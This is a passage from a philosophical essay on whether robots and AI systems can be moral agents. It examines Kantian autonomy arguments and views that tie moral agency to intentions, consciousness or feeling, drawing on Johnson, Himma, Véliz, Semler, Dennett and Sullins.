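In the abstract of *Acting vs. being moral*, Johnson and Axinn do not say what the right process is, and they mention neither the categorical imperative nor imagination. Reading them as Kantians on this point is an inference, but a reasonable one, because their remark about treating a rational being as an object draws on Kant.

Kant argues that one should act only on a maxim that one can will as a universal law. A maxim is the principle a person acts on, including both the act and its purpose. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant considers a man who needs to borrow money. The man knows that he won't be able to repay it, and that nobody will lend it to him unless he promises to.

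1. State the maxim. "When I need money, I will borrow it and promise to repay it, although I know I never will."
2. Universalise it. Suppose that everyone in need of money acts on this maxim as if by a law of nature.
3. Look for a contradiction. In that world nobody would believe such promises, so nobody would lend money because of them. The man is trying to get money by a method that couldn't work if everyone used it, so he cannot will both his maxim and the universal law.

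Kant's objection is that the man relies on other people's promises being believable while making an exception for himself. This would be wrong even if nobody found out, and Kant is not predicting that one lie will make everybody else start lying.

Some maxims fail for a different reason. Kant thinks that a world in which nobody ever helps anyone else is possible, but that no one could will it, because everyone will need help at times.

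The second step requires imagination in the everyday sense, because one has to picture a world that doesn't exist and work out what would happen to lending in it. Kant wrote in the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788) that we apply the moral law to actions through the understanding and not the imagination, so requiring imagination is at best an addition to his theory. Whether a machine can go through these steps is a separate question about what machines can do.

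The first step is harder than it looks. Suppose a patient refuses her tablet and the care robot falsely tells her that her daughter will visit at six. If its maxim is "when a patient refuses medicine, I will lie to her to make her take it", the test works as it did for the borrower. But if its maxim is "when a patient refuses medicine, I will produce the sentence that makes her most likely to swallow it", the maxim doesn't mention a lie. In *The Problem of the Possibility of an Artificial Moral Agent*, Fedotova (2023) uses an idea from the Kant scholar Barbara Herman to explain what is missing. Herman holds that people can't use the categorical imperative unless they already have some moral understanding of their actions. They get this from moral education, which teaches them to notice when a situation raises a moral question. Fedotova thinks that artificial systems lack this understanding.

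Kant draws a distinction close to the one between acting morally and being moral. A shopkeeper who charges an inexperienced customer the fair price because honesty is good for business acts in conformity with duty. His action has moral worth only if he does it from duty, that is, because it is right. Johnson and Axinn place the robot somewhat below this shopkeeper, who at least has a reason of his own. Kant also thought that people can never be certain they have acted from duty, since self-love may have influenced them without their noticing. Anyone who applies this standard to robots should therefore admit that humans can't prove they meet it either.

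### Kant's autonomy and the engineer's

The robots in this debate are "autonomous" in a sense that has little to do with Kant. For engineers, as Tollon explains, a system is autonomous if it can act independently of substantive human control. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist who works on lethal robots, states that he does not use the word in the philosophical sense of having free will. In *Autonomous Reboot*, White considers the term "moral governor", which refers to the programmed rules that guide robots like Arkin's. He thinks it is close to a contradiction in Kantian terms, because an agent governed by something else is not autonomous and so is not a moral agent.

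The word "autonomy" comes from the Greek for "self" and "law". For Kant, a person is autonomous because she can govern her actions by universal moral principles that she gives to herself. This is more than freedom to make one's own choices. Her will is heteronomous when something other than her own reason determines it, such as a craving or a threat. An engineer would call a robot vacuum cleaner autonomous because it finds its own way round a flat, but in Kant's sense it is heteronomous because someone else decided that it should clean.

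Kant wrote that if the ultimate cause of our actions lay in God, each of us would be a puppet or an automaton, like the mechanical flute player made by the French inventor Jacques de Vaucanson, built and wound up by the supreme craftsman. Such an automaton might be able to think, and it might believe that it acted spontaneously because the nearest causes of its movements were inside it. This would be an illusion, because the first cause would still be in someone else's power. Fedotova applies the passage to artificial intelligence. She argues that a machine's "will" is really the will of the people who developed it, and that if it does something unexpected, that is an error for them to correct.

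She also concludes that nobody should try to build moral principles into machines, because a human would have to choose the principles for them. She thinks designers should instead make machines obey the law, which a machine can do because it carries the will of its makers. Johnson and Axinn would not consider this enough for innately moral decisions, because they distinguish those from legal questions.

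A child doesn't choose her genes or her first moral lessons either, so it isn't obvious why only the robot is an automaton. Kant answers that a human being is subject to causes when considered as part of nature, but free when considered as she is in herself. She learns that she is free from her awareness that the moral law binds her. Fedotova thinks that machines belong entirely to nature. But Kant also held that nobody can observe freedom, because it does not belong to the world of appearances. If so, reading a robot's code would not show that it lacked freedom, any more than a brain scan would show that a nurse did. A Kantian can say that we have no reason to attribute freedom to the robot, but it is harder to claim to know that it has none. Kant called compatibilism a "wretched subterfuge", and most compatibilists would reject his way of setting up the problem.

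### Giving oneself the law

The most detailed Kantian case against robots is Benossi and Bernecker's *A Kantian Perspective on Robot Ethics*, a chapter of *Kant and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), edited by Kim and Schönecker. They begin with Kant's definition of the will as the ability to act according to one's representation of laws. They think a robot lacks this ability because it follows its rules blindly, whether somebody programmed them or it learned them. A stone also falls according to a law, but a person who keeps a promise because she thinks people ought to keep promises acts on her idea of a law.

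They then consider two interpretations of what it means to give oneself the law. On the strong one, an autonomous being contributes to making the moral law. Robots fail this condition because their rules would always come from what Kant called "an alien hand", even if the robots learned them from experience. Benossi and Bernecker prefer a weaker interpretation, which they take from Pauline Kleingeld and Marcus Willaschek. On this view, we do not make up the moral law, but we are the source of its binding force because we make it valid for ourselves. For example, a nurse who learned from her grandmother that lying is wrong is autonomous if she now holds herself to that rule.

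The weaker interpretation explains much better why the student nurse is moral even though other people taught her everything she knows. But it also makes the robot's origin less important, since where a rule came from no longer settles whether an agent is autonomous. Benossi and Bernecker write that robots "seem unable" to make the moral law valid for themselves, and they conclude that it is impossible to consider robots as rational agents. To justify that conclusion, they would need to explain what making a law valid for oneself consists of and why no machine could do it.

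*Can human and artificial agents share an autonomy, categorical imperative-based ethics* takes a more generous Kantian view, in which all agents, including animals, have autonomy. Artificial devices have no instincts or natural ends, but they produce representations of the world, and people give them laws and ends. By repeatedly applying these and learning from the results, a device might acquire some identity of its own. This describes how a device could develop stable rules, but a Kantian like Benossi would still ask whether the device regarded those rules as binding.

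### Moral feelings

In the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant lists four feelings that make people receptive to duty. Moral feeling is pleasure or displeasure at being aware that one's action agrees or conflicts with the moral law. Conscience is attention to an inner court in which practical reason judges what one has done. The other two are love of one's neighbour and respect for oneself. Kant says we can have no duty to have these feelings, only to cultivate them.

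These feelings differ from ordinary emotions because they result from the moral law rather than precede it. A nurse who helps a patient because she likes him may stop when he becomes rude. If she feels remorse after ignoring his call, it is because she recognises that she ought to have gone. Benossi and Bernecker argue that a robot whose rules could conflict with morality would also need some way for the moral law to affect it. Giving the care robot an alarm state triggered by screaming would therefore not be enough, even if the robot really felt alarmed.

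Dieter Schönecker, an editor of the collection whose own chapter is subtitled "Why Practical Reason Cannot Be Artificial", has suggested that these feelings play an important part in how we know the moral law. If people know that they are under an obligation partly by feeling respect for it, a machine without feelings could store the sentence "lying is wrong" and still not know that it must not lie. This would give Johnson and Axinn a clear account of what the robot lacks and connect their second and third reasons against lethal robots, which they list separately. It would also make their conclusion depend on whether machines can have feelings, which Kant's ethics can't settle.

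### A moral robot would have to be able to do wrong

Anthony Beavers turns the Kantian standard against Kant in *What Can A Robot Teach Us about Kantian Ethics?* His argument can be set out in five steps:

1. For Kant, the moral law appears as an "ought" only to a being that might not follow it.
2. Unless an agent is under an "ought", we can't hold it morally accountable.
3. So to build a genuine moral agent, engineers would have to give it the possibility of acting immorally.
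4. We can't morally want such robots. We should want robots that only simulate moral behaviour.
5. But if that is what we should want of robots, why should we want anything different of human beings?

Beavers thinks Kant has no good answer, because Kant presumes that humans are fallen creatures, an assumption that comes from religion rather than reason.

Johnson and Axinn could accept the first four steps. A hospital wants a robot that always gives the right drug, and patients benefit from that reliability even if it means that the robot acts morally without being moral. Engineers also couldn't make the robot moral just by letting it go wrong. If a random number generator made a care robot poison one patient in a thousand, the robot could behave badly but would have no control over whether it did.

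The last step is weaker. We want our friends to be honest with us, but few of us would want someone to alter their brains so that they couldn't lie. We value their choice to be honest, and we already live with people who can choose. But a hospital ordering a robot can decide whether to bring a new source of wrongdoing into the world.

Kant does allow for beings that are never tempted, such as God, whose "holy will" necessarily agrees with the moral law, so that no "ought" applies. Benossi and Bernecker doubt that a perfectly reliable robot could have a holy will and so be moral without being able to do wrong. They note that we can perceive robots but not God or angels, though they admit that this may be beside the point. Their better reason is that a robot's rules can conflict. A self-driving car may have one rule to protect human life and another to keep its passengers comfortable. Its designers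 can rank these rules, but a holy will would have no competing rules that needed ranking.

### Whether anyone may build a Kantian robot

Ryan Tonkens argued in 2009 that machine ethics, the project of building machines that behave ethically, faces a dilemma if it follows Kant. As White reconstructs the argument, if engineers fail to build truly moral machines, the machines will always need human direction. If they succeed, they will have created a rational and free being, which violates the categorical imperative. Kant also stated the imperative as a command to treat humanity never merely as a means but always also as an end. Engineers would be making the robot for our purposes and so, according to Tonkens, treating it merely as a means.

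Tonkens adds that such a robot would deserve everyone's respect and a status like that of human beings, including rights. He assumes that machine ethicists don't want this. They want a robot that is always ethical, and he says it would have no free will because its rules would predetermine everything it did. A military robot of this kind could not hold its fire if it received sound orders to shoot. Tonkens calls the whole aim "anti-Kantian".

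Tonkens's charge that engineers would be using a Kantian robot merely as a means does not hold in every case. Parents sometimes have a second child partly to give the first one company, and they wrong the child only if they go on to treat her as nothing but a companion. Likewise, engineers might build a Kantian robot to work on a hospital ward and then let it leave. The charge would hold if they built the robot, sold it and switched it off at will, which is how robots are usually treated.

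White agrees with Tonkens that a Kantian robot would have to be free to act immorally sometimes, and that most machine ethicists do not want such a robot. Unlike Tonkens, he thinks the categorical imperative requires us to create fully autonomous artificial agents rather than forbidding it. He looks for a formal property that all autonomous agents share, whatever they are made of, and holds that a robot with this property would necessarily belong to the moral community. We would then have to give it rights, whether or not we had wanted to. He compares engineers to parents, who are responsible both for how their children behave and for how they raise them.

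The claim that we must create such agents is much stronger than the claim that we must respect them once they exist. Kant's ethics imposes duties to rational beings, but we can't owe anything to a robot that nobody has built. Benossi and Bernecker take nearly the opposite view to White, holding that it is permissible to prevent robots from ever becoming moral persons because our intention in doing so would be consistent with respect for human life and its rational nature.

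Tonkens's argument is hard to reconcile with Johnson and Axinn's. He thinks that building a Kantian robot would wrong it, which assumes such a robot is possible. If Johnson and Axinn are right that no robot could be moral, then on a Kantian view no robot is an end in itself, and engineers can't wrong one by using it merely as a means. Someone who finds both arguments appealing could still say that engineers should not try to build a Kantian robot, because they will either fail or wrong the robot they build.

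## Accounts that require intentions, consciousness or feeling

Aaron Johnson and Axinn think robots reach their answers in the wrong way, but they say little about what the right way involves. Three other philosophers are more specific about what a machine lacks. Deborah Johnson says it lacks intentions, Kenneth Himma says consciousness, and Carissa Véliz says the ability to feel pleasure and pain. All three defend versions of the standard account, but their arguments are independent, so an objection that defeats one may not defeat the others.

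### An intention to act

Deborah Johnson, in *Computer systems* (2006), borrows her account of action from earlier work with a colleague. Behaviour counts as an action, and so becomes a proper subject for moral evaluation, only if it meets five conditions:

1. There is an agent with an internal state, made up of beliefs, desires and other intentional states. One of these must be an "intending to act".
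2. There is an outward, embodied event, as when the agent moves.
3. The internal state causes the outward event.
4. The outward event has an effect.
5. The effect is on a moral patient, whom it can harm or help.

The care robot that gave a woman the wrong drug meets the last four conditions. Its arm moved, a change in its software made the arm move, a pill ended up in her cup, and she became ill. Johnson argues that a computer's internal states differ from its outward ones even though both are physical, because brain states are physical too and we still distinguish them from the movements of arms and legs.

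Everything therefore depends on the first condition, and her argument is roughly:

1. A moral agent must be able to act.
2. Behaviour is an action only if mental states cause it, including an intending to act.
3. An intending to act arises from the agent's freedom.
4. Computer systems do not have this kind of freedom. (This premise carries the weight.)
5. So computer systems are not moral agents.

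An intending to act is more than a desire. In Johnson's example, John believes that Mary is about to do something terrible, wants to stop her, sees a gun and shoots. Jack has the same beliefs and desires but doesn't shoot. John forms an intending to act and Jack does not, and Johnson attributes this difference to their freedom. She admits that this freedom makes human behaviour "somewhat mysterious", but she thinks morality would make no sense without it.

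She also denies that computers have any mental states. But she says they would lack intendings to act even if we counted some of their states as mental, so proving that the care robot had beliefs would not refute her.

A defender of machines might point out that some learning systems are not deterministic either. Johnson answers that we can't know whether their indeterminism resembles ours in the way that matters morally. This is a fair reply to someone who claims that robots are free, but it doesn't support her own conclusion that computers can never be moral agents, because it leaves open the possibility that the two are alike in that way.

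### A map and its reader

Johnson denies that computers have intendings to act, but she says that they have intentionality. These claims are compatible given the philosopher John Searle's distinction between intrinsic and derived intentionality.

Suppose a map by the hospital lift shows the pharmacy as a red square. The square is about the pharmacy only because the people who made the map chose it for that purpose and visitors read it that way, so its intentionality is derived. If damp happened to leave the same pattern on a cave wall, it would not be a map of anything. If a nurse reads the map and comes to believe that the pharmacy is on the second floor, her belief is about the pharmacy without anyone having to interpret it. Her belief therefore has intrinsic intentionality, which some philosophers call "original".

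According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Searle thinks that all language is like the map, because words derive their meaning from the more basic intentionality of the mind or brain. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), he also distinguishes more broadly between features that things have in themselves and features that depend on an observer. A bathtub has its mass whatever anyone thinks about it, but it is a bathtub only because people use it as one. In his view, intentionality and consciousness are features of the first kind, while computation is of the second, except when a conscious mind does the computing, as when someone adds up a bill in her head. If he is right, running a program could not give a robot beliefs, because whether it is running a program at all depends on how people interpret it.

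The intentionality that Johnson grants to computers comes from people in a similar way. A designer makes a system that responds in certain ways to certain inputs, and a user supplies the inputs for her own purposes. Search engines and landmines are both examples. Suppose a child steps on a landmine many years after a war and dies. Neither the designer nor the soldiers who laid it meant to kill that child, but their intentions explain why it was there and why it exploded. If a boulder had given way under the child instead, the causes would have been just as mechanical, but nobody would have designed the boulder to fall.

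She therefore calls computers and other artefacts "moral entities". They are not moral agents, but they are not morally neutral in the way boulders are. She thinks the same applies to a program that searches the Internet for vulnerable computers, infects them with a worm, and learns which methods work best. Its designer and user may no longer know how it does this, but, she writes, "Even when it learns, it learns as it was programmed to learn." The designer and user took a risk by releasing something they didn't fully understand. They and the program are all parts of one action.

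On this view, the manufacturer, the hospital and the robot together gave the woman the wrong drug, and an investigator should examine all three. This is better than treating the robot as a neutral tool, because a robot that will hand out pills without checking wristbands is dangerous even before anyone switches it on.

### Human desires have outside causes too

As with Kant's automaton, one can object that people don't choose their genes or upbringing either. If the robot's goals aren't its own because it has a maker, it is unclear why the nurse's goals are her own.

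Searle's distinction doesn't answer this objection, because "derived" doesn't mean "caused by someone else". The nurse believes that a patient is allergic to penicillin because a doctor wrote it in the patient's notes, but the belief is still hers. The map, by contrast, is about the pharmacy only as long as people are disposed to read it that way. To show that the care robot's record is like the map, one would have to show that the record would be about nothing if nobody interpreted it, not just that a designer put it there. The record also differs from the map because the robot uses it to find the right bed, while the map just hangs on the wall. Some philosophers, though not Searle, think that the right kind of use could make the record about the ward even if nobody interpreted it.

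Johnson could reply that our intendings come from our freedom and not just from desires that other people gave us, but her example of John and Jack makes this hard to accept. If Jack held back because he was more afraid of prison, the two men didn't have the same desires after all, and ordinary causes explain why only John fired. If there was no such difference, John's shot seems no more than bad luck. Some theories of free will try to solve this problem, but she doesn't defend one. She gives us good reason to keep asking about designers and users, but much weaker reason to think no machine could ever form an intention.

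### Accountability and consciousness

Himma thinks a sophisticated computer could be an agent if it can act, even though it was manufactured. He defines an artificial agent as one that other agents manufacture out of existing materials. Not everything that does something performs an act. A tree grows leaves, for example, but growing them isn't an act. A dog performs acts, so it is an agent, but it isn't a rational agent because it can't deliberate about reasons.

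*Moral* agency, he thinks, requires more. The survey *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020) quotes his definition from 2009, on which a moral agent is an agent that can choose freely, deliberate about what it ought to do, and understand and correctly apply moral rules in paradigm cases. His argument is roughly:

1. A moral agent is accountable for its behaviour.
2. Only something that can choose freely and knows right from wrong is accountable.
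3. Accountability, free choice and knowing right from wrong all presuppose consciousness. (This premise carries the weight.)
4. So only a conscious being can be a moral agent.

For Himma, an agent chooses freely only if it directly causes what it does. If someone injects you with a drug that makes you uncontrollably angry and you hit the next person you see, you haven't freely chosen to do so. To know right from wrong, you need moral concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible" and a grasp of basic principles, such as that it is wrong to harm people who have done nothing to deserve it. You also have to notice which facts make a principle relevant, for example that the gun you are pointing at someone's head is loaded. And you have to apply the principles correctly in the clearest cases, for example by recognizing that the rule against murder forbids setting fire to a person.

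Himma acknowledges that none of these conditions mentions consciousness. He adds it mainly because he thinks praise, blame, reward and punishment are rational responses only to beings that can experience states like pride and shame.

This may be a good reason not to scold a robot, but an agent can be to blame even when scolding it is pointless. Suppose a nurse deliberately poisons a patient and falls into a permanent coma that night. Scolding her would be pointless, but she is still to blame. Himma could point out that she was conscious when she did it, but then he needs to explain why consciousness matters at the time of the act. Her inability to feel shame afterwards doesn't explain that. Jen Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, makes a similar distinction about praise. If we praise people to make them happy, it would be a mistake to praise an agent that can't be happy.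 But if that agent helped a stranger because it was the right thing to do, it could still be praiseworthy.

Knowing right from wrong may not require experience either. Semler points out that someone who knew that pain matters morally, and knew which brain activity accompanies it, could recognise another person's pain without feeling anything themselves.

Himma's third premise may seem obvious partly because "conscious" has two meanings. Information is access conscious if it is available for reasoning, memory and other mental processes, while phenomenal consciousness is having experiences. We excuse a sleepwalker who knocks over a drip stand because she didn't know what she was doing. This seems to be a failure of access, so it doesn't show that a moral agent must have experiences. Semler accepts that moral agents need access consciousness and denies only that they need phenomenal consciousness.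 Neil Levy has made a similar claim about moral responsibility, which Madva disputes in *Equal Rights for Zombies?* (2019). Himma's appeal to pride and shame is about experience, so he needs the stronger claim that moral agents must have phenomenal consciousness, which he mostly assumes.

Even if he is right, machines could still be moral agents if they could be conscious. His definition includes accountability, so his conclusion is about full moral agents. Floridi and Sanders could accept that conclusion and still say that the care robot was the source of an evil.

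### Moral zombies

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, tries to explain why experience matters. She imagines a "moral zombie", a philosophical zombie that gives to charity and betrays people as we do but never feels guilt, shame or empathy. She agrees that we can imagine such a creature doing good and harm, as hurricanes do, but denies that we can coherently imagine it as a moral agent.

She thinks algorithms already resemble moral zombies in some respects. They help decide who gets a job and who goes to jail, and as far as anyone can tell they feel nothing. She admits that she can't prove this, just as she can't prove that rocks feel nothing.

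Véliz argues that a moral agent must be autonomous in the right sense and accountable to others. She considers eight meanings of "autonomy" and rejects most of them as tests of moral agency. Operating without human help, which she takes to be Floridi and Sanders's meaning, is not enough because a tornado can do that too. Being authentic isn't necessary, because someone who distrusts her own convictions and imitates other people is still a moral agent. (This is a problem for Aaron Johnson and Axinn, who treat imitation as a reason to deny that robots are moral agents.) The meanings she accepts are governing oneself and responding to reasons.

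Suppose a robot sees a man struggling with his shopping and offers to carry it. For a human helper, the man's aching arms are a reason to help. Véliz thinks that the robot has only an instruction, because it doesn't want to relieve him and has no idea what aching arms feel like. She adds that we can't persuade an algorithm with good reasons and can only program it. This was easier to say in 2021. Chatbots now often change their answers when a user gives them an argument, so Véliz would have to say that they respond to the words without appreciating what makes them a reason. Her case then depends on what it takes to appreciate a reason:

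1. A moral agent must be able to respond to moral reasons as reasons, including the reason that an action would hurt someone.
2. To do this, it must understand what it means to inflict pain.
3. Nothing can understand this without having felt pain or something like it. (This premise carries the weight.)
4. Algorithms have never felt anything.
5. So algorithms are not moral agents.

A moral zombie standing on a woman's foot might move when she tells it that this hurts and asks it to move. Véliz doubts that the zombie would be responding to the woman's reason, because it has never felt pain. She thinks some sense of what pleasure and pain are like would be enough, even if the zombie had never felt that particular pain, since people who have never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour.

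She also thinks feeling supplies the motive to act morally, following Hume's view that beliefs alone can't move us to do so. For example, we decide against hurting someone because we flinch when we imagine it. For an AI that felt nothing, "values" would just be items on a list, perhaps with numerical weights. She concludes that Moor's explicit ethical agents would have to be full ethical agents, because no machine could reliably work out what to do in moral situations without sentience.

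One of Véliz's examples is a robot programmed not to make people cry, which would refuse to vaccinate children. The programmer could add an exception for vaccines, but there would always be other cases that nobody had thought of. She thinks that such a robot would only ever follow a substitute for morality. Semler, responding to similar arguments by other philosophers, says that if we can't write morality down as a set of rules, the problem is with machines that follow a rulebook, not with machines that lack consciousness. This seems right, because a robot that learned from thousands of nurses might be very good at knowing when to let a child cry even if it felt nothing.

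### People with blunted feelings

Psychopaths can be highly intelligent and show no remorse, but most of us still regard them as moral agents and blame them for what they do. If we are right, it seems that moral agents don't need to feel guilt or sympathy.

In reply, Véliz agrees with Levy that psychopaths are not full moral agents, because they can report what other people consider wrong but have no moral convictions themselves. She also points out that psychopaths are sentient. She claims only that sentience is necessary for moral agency, and allows that moral emotions may be necessary too.

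The second reply is correct. A psychopath who burns his hand feels pain, so he is not a moral agent without sentience. But the reply raises a problem for her third premise, which held that having felt pain allows us to understand why hurting people is wrong. The psychopath has felt pain and, according to Véliz, still doesn't understand. Something else must make the difference, presumably caring about other people's pain, and she would need to show that nothing can care without feeling. She cites evidence that psychopaths who tolerate more pain tend to be more callous, and suggests that they may be less sentient than other people. But everyone in that evidence feels something, so it is weak evidence about a being that feels nothing.

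Semler suggests that psychopaths might be bad moral agents, who understand that an action is wrong and do it anyway. Or they might fail to be moral agents because they are poor at governing themselves rationally, not because they lack sympathy. She also discusses autistic people, whom philosophers have cited both for and against the view that moral agency requires empathy. Jeanette Kennett argues that autistic people lack empathy but can deliberate morally, so empathy isn't necessary. Elisa Aaltola relies on research suggesting that autistic people share other people's feelings but have more trouble identifying them, while psychopaths can identify feelings but don't share them. She concludes that moral agents need to share feelings. The two arguments start from incompatible descriptions of autistic people, and neither seems a good basis for a theory of moral agency.

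Whether a psychopath counts as a moral agent also depends on how much a moral agent has to understand. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a weak view on which a moral agent needs only the ability to obey moral rules, even if only from fear of punishment. Many psychopaths would qualify. On the Kantian view, an agent must be able to rise above its feelings and act for the sake of the moral law. An intermediate view requires only the ability to act from altruistic impulses. Véliz's view is closest to the intermediate one, so she can exclude psychopaths, but someone who held the weak view would have no reason to agree with her.

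A better test of Véliz's third premise might be a nurse who was born unable to feel physical pain. She has learned from other people's faces and words that needles hurt, and she warns children before an injection. It would be strange to say that she doesn't understand why she should warn them. Véliz could answer that the nurse has felt fear or grief and can extrapolate from those.

Semler doubts that extrapolation explains much. Someone who has been sad can't conclude from that that she understands what severe depression is like. We can't imagine what an octopus feels, but we understand that it is wrong to make one suffer. In these cases, it seems to be enough to know that someone is suffering and how badly. A being without experience could know this, and also that those in pain want it to stop. But everyone in these examples has felt something, so the examples don't show that a being that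 had never felt anything could understand suffering. Semler admits that no such being exists and that her case is partly speculative. She claims only that defenders of the consciousness requirement now have to explain why a small amount of felt pain would make the difference.

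## Accounts on which a machine could have intentional states without consciousness

If moral agents must be conscious, few philosophers would expect any of today's machines to be one. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 survey in which 3.39% of professional philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that current AI systems are conscious, while 82.42% rejected it or leaned against it. That survey predates ChatGPT, but in a later one AI researchers gave a median probability of 1% that any AI system had experiences in 2024.

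Some philosophers accept that moral agents need beliefs, desires and an understanding of morality, but deny that only conscious beings can have them. If they are right, proving that the care robot feels nothing would not settle whether it believed that the vial held the right drug.

### The intentional stance

You could predict a chess program's moves by reading its code, but it is usually easier to suppose that it wants to protect its queen and believes a bishop is threatening her. Daniel Dennett calls this taking the intentional stance. You assume that the system is rational, work out what it should believe given its information and what it should want given its purpose, and predict that it will act accordingly. If the care robot has a tablet for the patient in room 4 and finds the door shut, you can predict, without knowing anything about its program, that it will come back later.

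Freire and colleagues treat this method as a practical strategy whose success implies nothing about what the system is really like. Interpretationists, among whom Semler counts Dennett, hold that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them predicts and explains its behaviour well, and that having them involves nothing more. On their view, a robot whose behaviour could be predicted and explained this way would really have beliefs.

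A useful description can be false. Navigators can find their position by treating the stars as points on a huge sphere that turns around the Earth, even though no such sphere exists. An interpretationist can reply that astronomers have told us what is there instead of the sphere, but we have no such replacement for a nurse's belief that her patient is allergic to penicillin. She checks the notes, withholds the drug and warns the doctor, and a complete account of her neurons would explain this pattern of behaviour without showing that the pattern was an illusion.

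Ned Block's imaginary conversation machine, which looks up every reply in a vast table that somebody filled in beforehand, is a harder case. We could predict its replies very well by attributing beliefs to it, even though all it does is look up entries. Anyone who thinks the machine has no beliefs should conclude that whether a system has beliefs also depends on how it produces its behaviour.

The opposite worry is that interpretationism attributes beliefs too widely. We can predict that the heating will come on by saying that the thermostat wants the ward to be at 21 degrees and believes that it is colder. An interpretationist might accept that the thermostat has beliefs, but only to a trivial degree, because the pattern in its behaviour is so simple. This seems better than denying that it has beliefs because "it switches on below 21" predicts just as much, while no rule that short will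 predict a chess program. An engineer with enough time could predict the chess program from its code, and a being who could track every particle in the nurse's brain could predict her. If the pattern counted as belief only when nobody could make the predictions without it, the nurse would have no beliefs either.

Another option is to look at how the thermostat works. Suppose the ward is below 21 degrees 30% of the time, but 98% of the time when the thermostat's switch is closed. A closed switch is then evidence that the ward is cold. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller (2021), in *First-person representations and responsible agency in AI*, say that a system needs a correlation like this to detect something, but needs more to represent it. They borrow an account from Nicholas Shea, on which the system must use the correlation to produce some result from varied inputs and in varied conditions, and a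 process such as natural selection or learning from feedback must explain why it produces that result. An ordinary thermostat seems not to meet these conditions, because it has one input and has learned nothing, but a care robot that has learned which patients need longer to swallow seems to meet them.

The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig make a similar distinction when they classify artificial agents, and Søvik (2022) draws on their scheme in *How a non-conscious robot could be an agent*. Their simplest agents follow rules of the form "if A, then B", as a thermostat does. More complex agents model what would happen if they did A or B, compare the results with a goal, and can weigh one goal against another. If someone leaves a window open in winter, a thermostat will keep the heating on, whereas a robot with a goal and a model could work out that it should shut the window.

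These proposals exclude the thermostat for good reasons, but those reasons concern its internal workings. Anyone who adopts the proposals therefore gives up the claim that a system has beliefs simply because attributing them to it predicts its behavior well.

### Sullins's three requirements

John Sullins, a philosopher at Sonoma State University, applied a similar idea to robots. Sullins (2006), in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, argues that a robot can be a moral agent without being a person, and he asks three questions about it:

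- Autonomy: does the robot act without anyone directly controlling it? A surgical robot that a surgeon steers from another room does not.
- Intentionality: is its behaviour so complex that we can explain it only by attributing to it a disposition or "intention" to do good or harm?
- Responsibility: can we make sense of its behaviour only by assuming that it has a responsibility to some other moral agent?

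A robot is a moral agent if the answer to all three questions is yes. Bacteria and computer viruses are autonomous in this sense, but they don't meet the other two conditions. A robot that looked after elderly people would meet all three if it ran without direct control, seemed to act deliberately, and behaved in a way we could explain only by saying it believed it had a duty to care for them. Sullins adds that this belief can be "merely apparent", as long as it guides the robot in dealing with moral problems.

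Dennett set a stricter condition for moral culpability. In an essay on HAL, the computer that kills astronauts in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, he argued that a machine could have a guilty mind. But to be morally culpable, as Sullins reports, it would also need higher-order intentionality, meaning beliefs about its beliefs and desires about its desires. This requirement makes sense for the care robot. A nurse who can wonder whether she is mistaken about a vial has a reason to check the label, and if she doesn't, we blame her partly because she could have wondered. A robot that had beliefs about vials but none about its own beliefs could not doubt itself in this way. In 1998 Dennett thought no existing machine met this condition, but he saw no reason why a future one couldn't.

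Sullins's second and third tests depend on how we are forced to explain a robot's behavior, which varies with what we know. Nurses might only be able to explain it by the robot's sense of duty, while the engineer who repairs the robot could explain it by its code. Sullins says to choose a "reasonable" level of abstraction, but this brings back Floridi's difficulty about which level counts. He also thinks that a robot that passed all three tests would have moral rights as well as responsibilities, which is a lot to base on beliefs that may be only apparent. Semler groups him with Floridi and Sanders, as someone who allows for machine moral agency by revising what moral agency is.

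### Four capacities without experience

In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, which the *Canadian Journal of Philosophy* published in June 2025, Semler tries to reach a similar conclusion without lowering the standard. She imagines that engineers ask a group of philosophers to help them build a moral agent. They can give their robot any capacity they like except experience. By a moral agent she means roughly something that can act for moral reasons and can be morally responsible for what it does, so her conclusion is about full moral agents. The argument is:

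1. A moral agent must be able to act, have moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and understand morality.
2. None of these capacities requires phenomenal consciousness.
3. So unless moral agents need some further capacity that does require it, the robot could be a moral agent.

Semler accepts the usual view that actions are events that beliefs, desires and intentions cause in the right way. Suppose Kaitlyn takes her passport to Zurich because she believes that Switzerland is a country. It doesn't feel like anything for her to believe this. If Thea wants a marker to write on the whiteboard, her desire need not feel like anything either. Intending to do something seems to consist mostly in having a plan.

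Some theories define desire by pleasure. Semler objects that if satisfying a desire causes pleasure, the pleasure can't be the desire, because a cause is distinct from its effect. This objection works against the view that a desire is the pleasure of getting what you want, but not against the view that a desire is pleasure at the prospect of getting it, since that pleasure comes before the desire is satisfied.

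There is also a gap between Semler's examples and her conclusion, because Kaitlyn and Thea are conscious people. John Searle, who thinks that genuine representation depends on consciousness, could say that Kaitlyn's belief is a belief because she can bring it to mind. Semler's better argument is that the leading theories define a belief without mentioning experience, as an inner representation, a pattern of behaviour or a state with a certain causal role. A robot without experience could in principle have any of these. Searle would then have to show that all these theories are wrong.

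*Moral concepts.* Toddlers can act, but they aren't moral agents because they don't yet have concepts such as wrongness. Semler thinks that having a concept is, roughly, being able to use it accurately and flexibly. Someone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary should also be able to think that cats are cute. Someone with moral concepts should be able to tell a moral rule, such as the rule against hitting people, from a mere convention, such as the rule against wearing pyjamas to school.

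Raffaele Rodogno argues that nobody can fully grasp "morally wrong" without moral emotions. He compares someone who lacks them to a blind woman with a device that tells her the colour of whatever she touches. She can make many correct inferences about red, but not the ones that depend on how red looks, such as its connection with people's moods. Semler replies that the woman can learn that blue calms people, and even why, and that it would be too strict to say she has no concept of red just because she finds some inferences harder.

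Responding to a moral reason involves noticing it, treating it as a reason and letting it change what you do. For example, Aleks can take a quick path home, on which he would injure someone, or a slower, safe one. To respond to the moral reason, he has to notice the person, count the injury against the quick path and take the slow one. It must also be true that he would have decided differently if the facts had been different, for instance if the quick path had been empty. Véliz thinks that a moral agent must feel moved by such reasons. Semler answers that people sometimes do the right thing against their feelings, and we don't say that they were unresponsive to reasons.

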